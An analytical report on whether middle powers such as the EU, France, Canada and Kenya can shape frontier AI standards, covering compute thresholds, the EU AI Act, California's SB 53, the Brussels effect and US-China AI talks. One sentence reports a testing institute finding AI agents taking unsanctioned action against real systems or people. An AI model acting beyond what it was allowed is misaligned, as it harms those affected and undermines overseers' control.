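# The role of countries other than the United States and China in setting frontier AI standards

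## What counts as a standard for frontier AI, and who can set one

Frontier AI standards are the rules and specifications that govern how companies build, test, release and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Others are voluntary codes, engineering specifications, or policies that a company writes for itself. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, but people use them nearly everywhere, and governments elsewhere want a say in how the models behave and what their makers must prove about them. Their influence depends on the decision in question. A country without a frontier company can ban a product feature fairly easily, but it will find it much harder to change what a model learned in training.

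### Models and developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when newer ones overtake it. Legislators need a more stable definition, and so far they have mostly relied on computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, a law on large developers whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations.

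EU law begins with a broader class, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fits into many products that others build on it. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, though some models that meet this test may not qualify and some that fail it may. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Its developer then has extra duties, including evaluations and incident reports. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold if it is just as capable.

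The EU's heaviest duties can begin at a tenth of California's computation threshold. The EU threshold may also soon cover far more than the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary 2025 code by which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. In an opening statement, the experts who chaired the drafting say they had 5 to 15 companies in mind and warn that hundreds of models may pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

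The company or institute that trains a model is its developer. EU law calls it the provider once it puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based and whether customers reach the model through a download, a cloud service or someone else's app. A firm that adapts an existing model does not usually become a provider. The European Commission interprets the law as making it one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation.

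The distinction between open-weight and closed models also matters a great deal for foreign governments. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* notes that many Chinese models are open-weight, while the top American ones tend to be closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily.

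### Middle powers, and two awkward cases

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", though they usually look at military and material strength, regional influence and conduct in international bodies. Writers on AI have narrowed the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. The paper drops this wealth requirement because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding rules for developers. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a large market, as a rule-maker whose laws its neighbours copy, or as a participant in international talks on AI. Influence can also come from supplying something developers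 need, such as the chips that Taiwan makes.

France and Canada are borderline cases under that definition, since both have companies that train general-purpose models from scratch. Schwab and colleagues include both countries because, by outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Mistral has since moved closer. In October 2026 it previewed Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model that it describes as competitive with the strongest open models, and it released the model for download by the end of the month (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026). Mistral concedes that it trails the most advanced systems in some areas, including programming, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, a Romanian report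 that draws on CNBC. The same report puts the training run at two months, and Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is only a rough guess, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be enough to trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties but well short of California's definition of a frontier model, so whether France hosts a frontier developer may depend on which threshold one uses.

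Cohere has focused on smaller, customised models for businesses, as BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* explains, and does not compete to build the largest ones. Its planned merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha would give it headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The merger was expected to close in 2026, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*.

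### How to test, and how much is too much

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to build, measure, test or document something. A normative standard is a rule about what a model or its developer should do. People often use the word "standards" for both without distinguishing them.

An uplift study is one way to measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, set both groups the same tasks, and compare the results. A technical standard would specify how many participants there should be, which harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones, and how hard the researchers must try to get around the model's refusals. Suppose that novices complete a fifth of the steps without the model and a third with it. Refining the experiment can't settle whether that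 is too much help to release the model. Somebody has to set a normative standard by deciding how much added risk is tolerable in exchange for the model's benefits.

At present, developers usually decide how much risk from their models is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including uplift studies, and to set measurable risk tiers in advance, but lets them choose the acceptable level of risk. California's SB 53 covers the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, for example through "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. Here too, large developers define the thresholds for judging whether a model could pose such a risk, as the text in AGORA shows.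 In practice, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that new models would help novices build biological weapons, and released the models after adding safeguards.

The two kinds of standard overlap, though, because whoever writes a test protocol also settles a little of the normative question, often without outsiders noticing. SB 53 excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A test that follows this rule has to let the comparison group search the internet, which will lower the measured uplift. Testing trained biologists instead of novices would change the result again.

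### Where a rule or a value can enter a model

**Training data** comes first. The developer collects text, images and other material from across the internet, then filters it. It can remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge or decide how much of the material is in Korean or Swahili. Mistral, for instance, reports training Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, which was the company's own decision. Outside governments have only partial influence over this stage. EU law requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission, but neither requirement determines the mix of views or languages in the data.

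**Post-training** is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. The developer picks the raters and writes their instructions, so it shapes many small judgements about what is helpful, rude or biased. Foreign governments have no direct role in these decisions, though the EU's duties on systemic risk may affect them indirectly, since a company that has to reduce a risk may do so by retraining the model. Open weights allow more direct influence, because a university or government can continue training a published model with its own raters.

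**Written behaviour rules** overlap with post-training because some developers write a long document describing how the model should behave, then train the model to follow it. The document covers what the model should refuse, how it should handle political disputes and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The company writes the document and can change it at any time. A foreign government can lobby for changes or require the company to publish the document. To dictate a clause, it would need a law about how models behave and a way to check that deployed models follow the clause.

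**Filters** are separate software that blocks certain requests or answers. Whoever runs the finished product, either the developer or a business customer, controls them. This is probably the easiest stage for an outside government to influence, since a company can switch on a filter in one country without changing the model. Companies already vary such controls by audience. Before releasing Large 4, for example, Mistral gave selected testers the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. But the model can still produce the answers a filter blocks, and someone running open weights at home can leave the filter off.

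**Release tests** come next, and here too the developer makes the final decision. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code promise a full assessment of systemic risk before they put a model on the EU market, and they must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI developers, of the framework they use. Governments can also take part by invitation. State authorities were among the early testers of Large 4, but Mistral announced before those tests were over that it would release the weights by the end of the month. Taking part has some value, especially for an open-weight model, where the test before release is the last one that can stop anything, but it gives governments much less power than a veto would.

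**Conditions of sale and use**, the last stage, determine who may buy access, in which countries and for what purposes. The developer writes the licence and the usage policy, but an outside government has the most control at this stage because the sale happens on its territory. The AI Act's duties apply when a model enters the EU market, and a ministry that buys AI for its hospitals can put its own terms in the contract.

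Outside governments therefore have the most influence near the end of the process, after the developer has made the choices that most shape the model. They can try to affect those choices by setting conditions of sale that a company can meet only by changing an earlier step. This is the hope behind the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, but whether it works for AI is disputed.

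### Who can compel whom

Four kinds of body set rules or try to, and news reports often mention them in one breath. They have very different powers.

A regulator can give orders, but only within its jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's technical documentation, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules for general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that stay off the EU market have no obligations to the AI Office.

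Standards bodies bring together engineers, company staff and other specialists to agree on specifications, but they cannot force firms to follow them. Standards gain legal weight when laws refer to them. When the European Commission requests a European technical standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal duties the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, run the joint committee that is drafting such standards for the AI Act. California's SB 53 ties standards to law more loosely. It requires large developers to publish how they approach incorporating national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but they could presumably comply while making little use of those standards.

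Testing institutes are government bodies that evaluate models. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU's safety chapter, the chairs praise it for hiring world-class experts even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". In July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. Such a finding may embarrass a developer or alarm a minister, but the institute cannot use it to hold back a release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample likewise lacks the power to act on what it finds.

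Diplomatic forums have the least direct power over developers. Schwab and colleagues describe the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process as the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by how advanced a system is, an idea later rule-makers can borrow. But companies can choose whether to comply. Even a treaty such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds only the states that ratify it, and companies have no obligations under it until those states write its terms into domestic law.

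These bodies also rely on one another. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code over nine months, with comments from the companies it would affect. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with a binding law. An institute with no enforcement powers could develop a test method that a standards committee adopts and a regulator later enforces.

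The question of who sets the standards for frontier AI therefore has two parts. The first is who decides now, at each stage from the training data to the contract of sale. The second is how everyone else can change the result, whether through a market, a standards committee, a testing laboratory or a supply of something the developers need.

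## The case that the United States and China will decide

Many people think that other governments can do little to shape frontier AI standards. In *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) argue that the United States and China will control the future of AI and could reduce much of the world to "technological vassalage". They write that countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom can use the best systems only while Washington or Beijing allows it. In their view, these countries will suffer AI's harms whether or not they share its benefits, and lack the leverage to shape how it develops.

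To turn this into a claim about the values that models carry, one needs four premises:

1. Only the United States and China build frontier models.
2. Building a model fixes its values.
3. People everywhere else will use those models.
4. Nothing that other countries do changes how developers build them.

If all four are true, Americans and Chinese will choose the values and everyone else will live with them. If any one is false, other countries can have some influence. They might build rival models, retrain imported ones, do without them, or pressure the developers.

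Winter-Levy and Leicht defend three of the four premises. They do not claim the other, that building a model fixes its values, and people who draw conclusions about values from arguments like theirs often omit this step. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) comes closest to stating it, warning that reliance on American or Chinese AI could narrow other countries' choices in culture and politics as well as in industry and defence. Winter-Levy and Leicht also put the last premise more mildly. They write that middle powers' views on regulation carry "scant weight" with the leading companies and governments, which leaves room for a little influence.

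Whether the country that builds a model determines its values depends on how closely models reflect their country of origin and how much later users can train away. Whether everyone will use American and Chinese models depends on what other countries can build and how much they would lose by using weaker models. The claim that outsiders cannot change how developers work is the broadest of the four, and testing it requires looking at EU law and its enforcement, technical standards, government testing, the laws that other countries copy from the EU, and the supplies that developers need. The claim about who builds frontier models is the easiest to check because counts already exist.

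### How concentrated frontier AI is

Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the United States and China have 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and 90% of its computing power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal gives shares of computing power that also add up to 90% but are split very unevenly between the two countries. Brookings cites a South Korean science ministry count of "notable" models (a label from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI) and an investment estimate from Stanford University's AI Index.

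| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters (linked AI chips), May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% in total | Segal |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | Europe 3 | Segal |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | Brookings, from the Korean ministry |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | – | Brookings, from Stanford |

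The investment gap exaggerates China's weakness, because the Chinese total leaves out much state-directed funding. The hardware shares may also exaggerate it, because Chinese companies have been able to rent chips in data centres abroad. The Trump administration moved to restrict this practice in November 2026, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Researchers are even harder to assign to a country. Segal notes that China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. The label "notable" is also looser than "frontier". South Korea's eight notable models are striking for a country with its resources, but Brookings judges that they do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

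Winter-Levy and Leicht expect the lead to last because computing power produces better models, which attract users, whose payments buy more computing power. They see no sign that companies such as Mistral and Cohere are closing the gap. China's growth is harder to explain this way. If the two counts of notable models are comparable, China's output more than doubled in a year while America's grew by about half, although China had a fifth of America's share of computing power.

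The premise that only the United States and China have frontier developers holds under a strict definition such as California's, since neither Mistral nor Cohere appears to have crossed that threshold. China's place at the frontier is less certain than other countries' absence from it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Donald Trump put the American lead at a year or more after his September summit with Xi Jinping. Trump has good reason to exaggerate, but if he is even roughly right, the most capable models at any given moment are American. China's influence abroad would then come mostly from models slightly behind the frontier, which Brookings points out are open-weight and cost users very little to obtain. This is a problem for the view that only the leaders matter, because if a country can spread its models without being first, a good French or Korean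 open-weight model could spread too.

### How Washington and Beijing act on the view

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration described AI as a race that the United States must win. It proposed to speed up innovation, build infrastructure at home, and promote "American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" (quoted in *AI Governance and Geopolitics*, 2026, from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank). Trump paired the plan with an executive order to promote exports of the whole American "stack", the layers of technology from chips and data centres up to software. Such exports can also spread American standards, because a country that runs its hospitals on American chips and models will presumably find American specifications the easiest to adopt.

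China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan the same month. In August 2025 its State Council followed with the AI+ Initiative, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. The initiative describes AI as an international public good that countries should share under the United Nations, and it favours open-source AI. CERRE interprets this support for open source partly as a way to spread the technology, and adds that China may prefer open source because it lacks AI companies with global reach.

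The United States has also gathered partners through the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, and China through its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. CERRE finds that Washington will cooperate only on its own priorities, above all its rivalry with China, while Beijing wants a global system under the UN but does not expressly ask for uniform rules. CERRE also suggests that American officials may have drawn China into the race by taking its long-term planning targets "both literally and seriously".

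This recruiting fits poorly with the idea that everyone else is bound to use American and Chinese models, because governments that were sure of their customers would not need to work so hard for them. A defender of that idea can answer that the customers are only choosing between two suppliers. That may be true for the most advanced systems, but a buyer with two suppliers can still bargain. Winter-Levy and Leicht give the example of Malaysia, which courts investment from both countries.

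### What Trump and Xi have agreed on AI

The United States and China could set frontier AI standards separately, each for its own models, or together. In 2026 they began discussing AI regularly, but they have agreed on little that would bind a developer.

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first AI dialogue in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's udn. During Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage includes a duty for developers. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according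 to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), and Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would need an agreed definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. People close to the Chinese negotiators had similar questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, proposes that the November agenda start with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then cover which incidents the two sides must report, how fast, and what happens if one side fails to report one. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a say.

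In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, which is closer to a frontier standard (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That would be a normative standard, but for armies rather than developers, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military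 AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

The governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still proposing that they next discuss what developers must do before release. Trump and Xi also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

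There is therefore no joint American and Chinese standard for other countries to accept or resist. Those countries are also not party to these talks. If the exchange on testing produces a shared method, the United States and China, which host nearly all frontier developers, could agree on it before a standards committee elsewhere finishes its draft.

### Objections to the two-country picture

CERRE accepts that frontier models appear concentrated in a few mostly American firms, but finds the rest of the technology stack more fragmented. It thinks competition could spread power further as AI becomes a commodity. Amazon, Microsoft, the IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT gave the study support or input, and Samsung also gave input. CERRE states that none of them is responsible for the contents, but Amazon and Microsoft have an obvious interest in the finding that power in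 AI is widely contested.

Still, it is hard to dispute that the AI supply chain is fragmented. Even Winter-Levy and Leicht, who are far more pessimistic about middle powers, point out that every advanced chip factory needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. Suppliers might use this dependence to put pressure on those who build frontier models, but it does not show that a third country builds them. Cheap, adequate models would matter more directly, since they would reduce the value of being first. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that much depends on whether small gaps in performance prove decisive, and on whether followers can keep imitating the leaders about a year behind.

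Segal's essay suggests a different objection, that companies hold the power and countries merely host them. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks the leading companies could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt governments, or cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The objection is especially strong for values, because company staff write the behaviour documents and instruct the people who rate a model's answers. The companies also sometimes disagree with their own government. Trump dismissed calls from technology leaders for rules to "pace the frontier", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi’s US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026).

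Governments can still overrule the companies on their territory. Brookings reports that a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until officials lifted the controls. In China, Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. But the American order shows a power to stop access to a model, which is much less than the power to decide its values. A foreign ministry that wants to change how an American model handles its country's elections may have more success contacting the company than the State Department.

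The United States also has no single policy. Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for leaving a company tied to alleged chip smuggling off a trade blacklist, and Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November chip rule. Trump's own position is unclear. In the week of the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, while Mint cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Several states have passed AI laws that the White House opposes, and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that California could start cooperating with China before the federal government does.

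There is less evidence of division in China, whose policy CERRE describes as fairly stable since 2017. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December mostly agreed. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, describes them rejecting calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development. One of them, Gong Ke, nonetheless favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation.

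A quarrel among Americans helps other countries only if those countries can exploit it. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, says Xi's team must negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's. Smaller countries can look for friendly officials too, though most have much less to offer them.

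### From leading to deciding

The United States and China lead in capability, with the United States well ahead on most measures. *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), by J.P. Singh of George Mason University, describes research suggesting that other countries' moves also count, although people often infer from this lead that the contest is bilateral. Singh's team used topic modelling, a statistical method for finding themes in large sets of documents, to compare the AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. EU countries clustered around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on existing digital infrastructure, with Spain in both groups. Neither the United States nor China clustered with any other country.

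Singh concludes that other governments are learning from one another. This seems right, although their strategies could also be similar because they face similar problems. But a strategy is easy to write, and the analysis does not show that any developer in California trained a model differently because of one.

A country that wins the AI contest may not decide the values its models follow. An American company might train the best model in the world, then retrain it to satisfy a European rule and sell that version everywhere because maintaining two would cost too much. The United States would have won the race, but a European rule would determine part of the model's behaviour. Alternatively, the company might leave the model alone and add a filter for European users. The figures for chips, money and researchers would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one is happening.

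## The case that access to the European market shapes models everywhere

The idea that a company might retrain a model for Europe and then sell the same version everywhere comes from an older theory about trade. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set it out in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article she expanded into a book in 2020. She argues that the EU sets the rules for much of world commerce without negotiating treaties or threatening anyone. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules for what it sells them, and following those rules everywhere is often cheaper than running two production lines.

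### Bradford's five conditions

The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, Bradford links the two, saying that exporters that have already paid to comply lobby their home governments to impose the same rules on local competitors. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term loosely, and distinguishes the effect from EU law that applies directly to companies abroad. An American developer that changes a model for German customers is obeying EU law, and the de facto effect begins only when the developer also gives the changed model to its Brazilian customers.

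Bradford sets five conditions for this. The market has to be large, and the company has to depend on it. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected them, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adapted because they sold many cars there. The regulator also needs the capacity to write workable rules and to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. And it has to prefer strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the others. Until the 1980s the United States often set the strictest standards in consumer and environmental protection, and European firms adjusted to them.

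The fourth condition is that the target of the rule can't move away. Consumers rarely move abroad because of a product-safety law, but a tax on financial trades can push trading to another city.

The last condition is that the company can't easily act differently in different markets. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about her book, Bradford says this condition explains the most, because it shows why some EU rules spread and others stay in Europe. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. The EU's veto of General Electric's purchase of Honeywell ended the deal, even though both companies were American and the US Justice Department had approved it, because two firms can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, and the company can't separate its European users from the rest. Perhaps more often, the company could offer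 two versions, but doing so would cost too much. A company may also keep a single version to protect its reputation, so that customers elsewhere don't feel they are getting an inferior one.

### Data protection as the model case

The most cited example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. To comply, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data and recording users' consent. They then had little economic reason to maintain a weaker system for users outside the EU. Bradford adds that the law requires "privacy by design", so companies build protections into a product from the start and the EU in effect chooses the default settings.

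Even with the GDPR, companies responded differently. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend GDPR compliance to its customers worldwide. Facebook had promised a month earlier to apply parts of the law globally. Facebook presumably had more to lose by giving all its users full European rights, because it earned its money from advertising that relied on personal data.

Governments also borrowed from the European law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point to California's privacy legislation and to a 2021 Chinese law that gives citizens similar protection against companies, though not against the state. Some large technology companies also called for a US federal equivalent, which fits Bradford's account of exporters becoming lobbyists. But Siegmann and Anderljung report that researchers have shown company practice leading to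 foreign law for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. California and China may have borrowed from the European law because they liked it, not because companies lobbied for it.

### The company's calculation

A company facing a new EU rule can comply everywhere, keep a separate version for Europe, or leave the European market. Four amounts determine which is cheapest:

- C, the cost of complying at all, such as extra testing, data filtering or legal work.
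- S, the cost of separation: building a second version, then testing and updating it alongside the first.
- W, the cost of worldwide use: the sales a company loses, or the extra expense it bears, because customers outside Europe also get the compliant version.
- E, the profit from Europe, which the company gives up if it leaves.

Complying everywhere costs C + W, making a separate European version costs C + S, and leaving Europe costs E. The company picks the smallest of the three. C appears in the first two sums, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. An expensive rule may drive a company out of Europe, but if the company stays, the rule spreads only if W is smaller than S.

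Both examples in the table use invented numbers, in millions of dollars over a model's commercial life.

| | Rule that requires retraining | Rule that requires a document |
|---|---|---|
| C, compliance | 40 | 5 |
| S, separation | 300 | 1 |
| W, worldwide use | 60 | 20 |
| Comply everywhere (C + W) | **100** | 25 |
| Separate EU version (C + S) | 340 | **6** |
| Leave (E) | 900 | 900 |

In the retraining example, the EU requires developers to remove certain dangerous biology texts from the training data. The developer has not yet trained its next model, so filtering the data costs only $40 million. It would also lose $60 million in revenue because some laboratories outside Europe would pay less for a model that is less capable in biology. Offering them an unfiltered model would require a second training run and a second round of tests, which would cost $300 million. The developer therefore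 trains only the filtered model, and users outside Europe, such as a researcher in Japan, receive it too.

In the document example, the EU requires the company to give a confidential technical report to the regulator and to European business customers. Limiting the report to Europe costs the company almost nothing. Sharing it with customers worldwide would require more staff to answer questions and give competitors more chances to learn something useful, so the company doesn't. European customers get the report, but their model is the same as everyone else's.

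Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these results. If the developer could satisfy the biology rule by blocking certain questions from European accounts, separation might cost $10 million instead of $300 million, and the European version would be the better choice by $50 million to $100 million. If the developer earned only $80 million in Europe and had no such filter, it would leave the European market.

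### What Siegmann and Anderljung expected

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI. Bradford sees the worldwide spread of earlier EU rules as largely a by-product of building the single market. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that EU policymakers intended the AI Act as a global blueprint and relied on the Brussels effect to spread it.

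In August 2022, two years before the EU's AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung published a detailed analysis of whether it would shape AI systems outside Europe. Their most useful addition to Bradford's theory is "early forking". If a rule requires a fundamental change early in development, a company that wants to make the change only for Europe must maintain two separate lines of technology, which is expensive. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot requires no fork, so a company can easily show it only in Europe, although it might show it everywhere if customers took it as a sign of quality.

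They expected the clearest de facto effect among "high-risk" systems, which the proposed law defined by their use and which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect was more likely for medical devices and software for managing workers, which multinational companies sell in many countries, than for credit scoring, whose markets are more regional. They expected bans to have little effect outside Europe, because a company that withdraws a banned product there has no compliant version to sell elsewhere.

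Their forecast for foundation models, a common name for what the Act calls general-purpose models, was more conditional. They thought an effect was likely for some of these models, depending on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the law would cover such models directly, and whether compliance would require developers to split off a separate version early in development, for example through different pre-training.

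Four years after the forecast, parts of it still can't be tested. The final Act does cover general-purpose models directly, so one of the forecast's conditions has been met. (Anderljung was one of the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice that followed.) But the rules for high-risk systems, where the forecast was boldest, have been delayed. LexBlog describes a provisional deal of 7 May 2026 to defer the deadlines, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. A company has little reason to redesign its hiring software worldwide for a European duty that doesn't yet apply.

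Siegmann and Anderljung also thought other governments would probably copy parts of the law. Few have so far, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, which names Peru as the main exception. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the US federal government would not regulate more strictly than the EU. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the draft law, was more cautious. It summarises a report that predicted the Act would have worldwide consequences but only a limited Brussels effect.

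### How frontier AI fits the conditions

The EU has about 450 million consumers, many of them wealthy, and the leading American developers already sell there, so frontier AI seems to fit Bradford's theory on market size. Her example of the carmakers is a reason for caution, though, because the theory also depends on how easily a company can replace its European sales. A developer short of computing power might replace them quickly by using the same chips to serve customers in America or Asia. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away may have almost no European revenue to lose.

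The EU has strong regulatory capacity on paper. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that, besides fining developers and demanding documents, the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict or recall them. Bradford's theory requires these powers of exclusion, but the Commission has yet to show that it can use them against foreign companies.

European rules are also strict by comparison. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. California is stricter, or at least different, on some points. Its SB 53 attaches duties to "catastrophic risk", a category with no direct counterpart in EU law. Bradford anticipated that when two regulators are each stricter on different points, a company that can't divide its product may end up following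 a combination that neither of them wrote. The EU and California could therefore set a worldwide baseline together without agreeing on one.

Europe's users, like Bradford's consumers, stay where they are, and a developer cannot avoid the Act by moving its headquarters, since the Act applies to any company that sells in the EU. But a developer of open models can officially leave the market while its model remains available there. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes how Meta declined to sign the Code and added a notice to a model's download page that users should not deploy it in the EU. Campos expected the AI Office to reject this as a way of complying. Whether or not the notice is legally sufficient, Europeans can still download the weights.

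Siegmann and Anderljung add that compliance can affect demand, which Bradford's version underplays. If compliance makes a model noticeably worse or more expensive, European customers may buy less of it, so the developer would lose less by leaving Europe, and customers elsewhere may insist on the non-compliant version. In the calculation, E falls and W rises.

### The dispute over divisibility

Even if the first four conditions hold, the EU can only change what companies sell in Europe. Whether the change reaches anyone else depends on divisibility, on which two writers who have looked at the AI Act disagree.

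Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, thinks companies can vary AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (Schwab et al., 2026) summarises his argument. The GDPR made companies rebuild their infrastructure, but under the AI Act they can keep the same trained model in every market and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures. Building the model is the expensive part and happens only once, so a company can offer full documentation in Europe and the legal minimum elsewhere at little extra cost. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, because the duty to reduce their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself.

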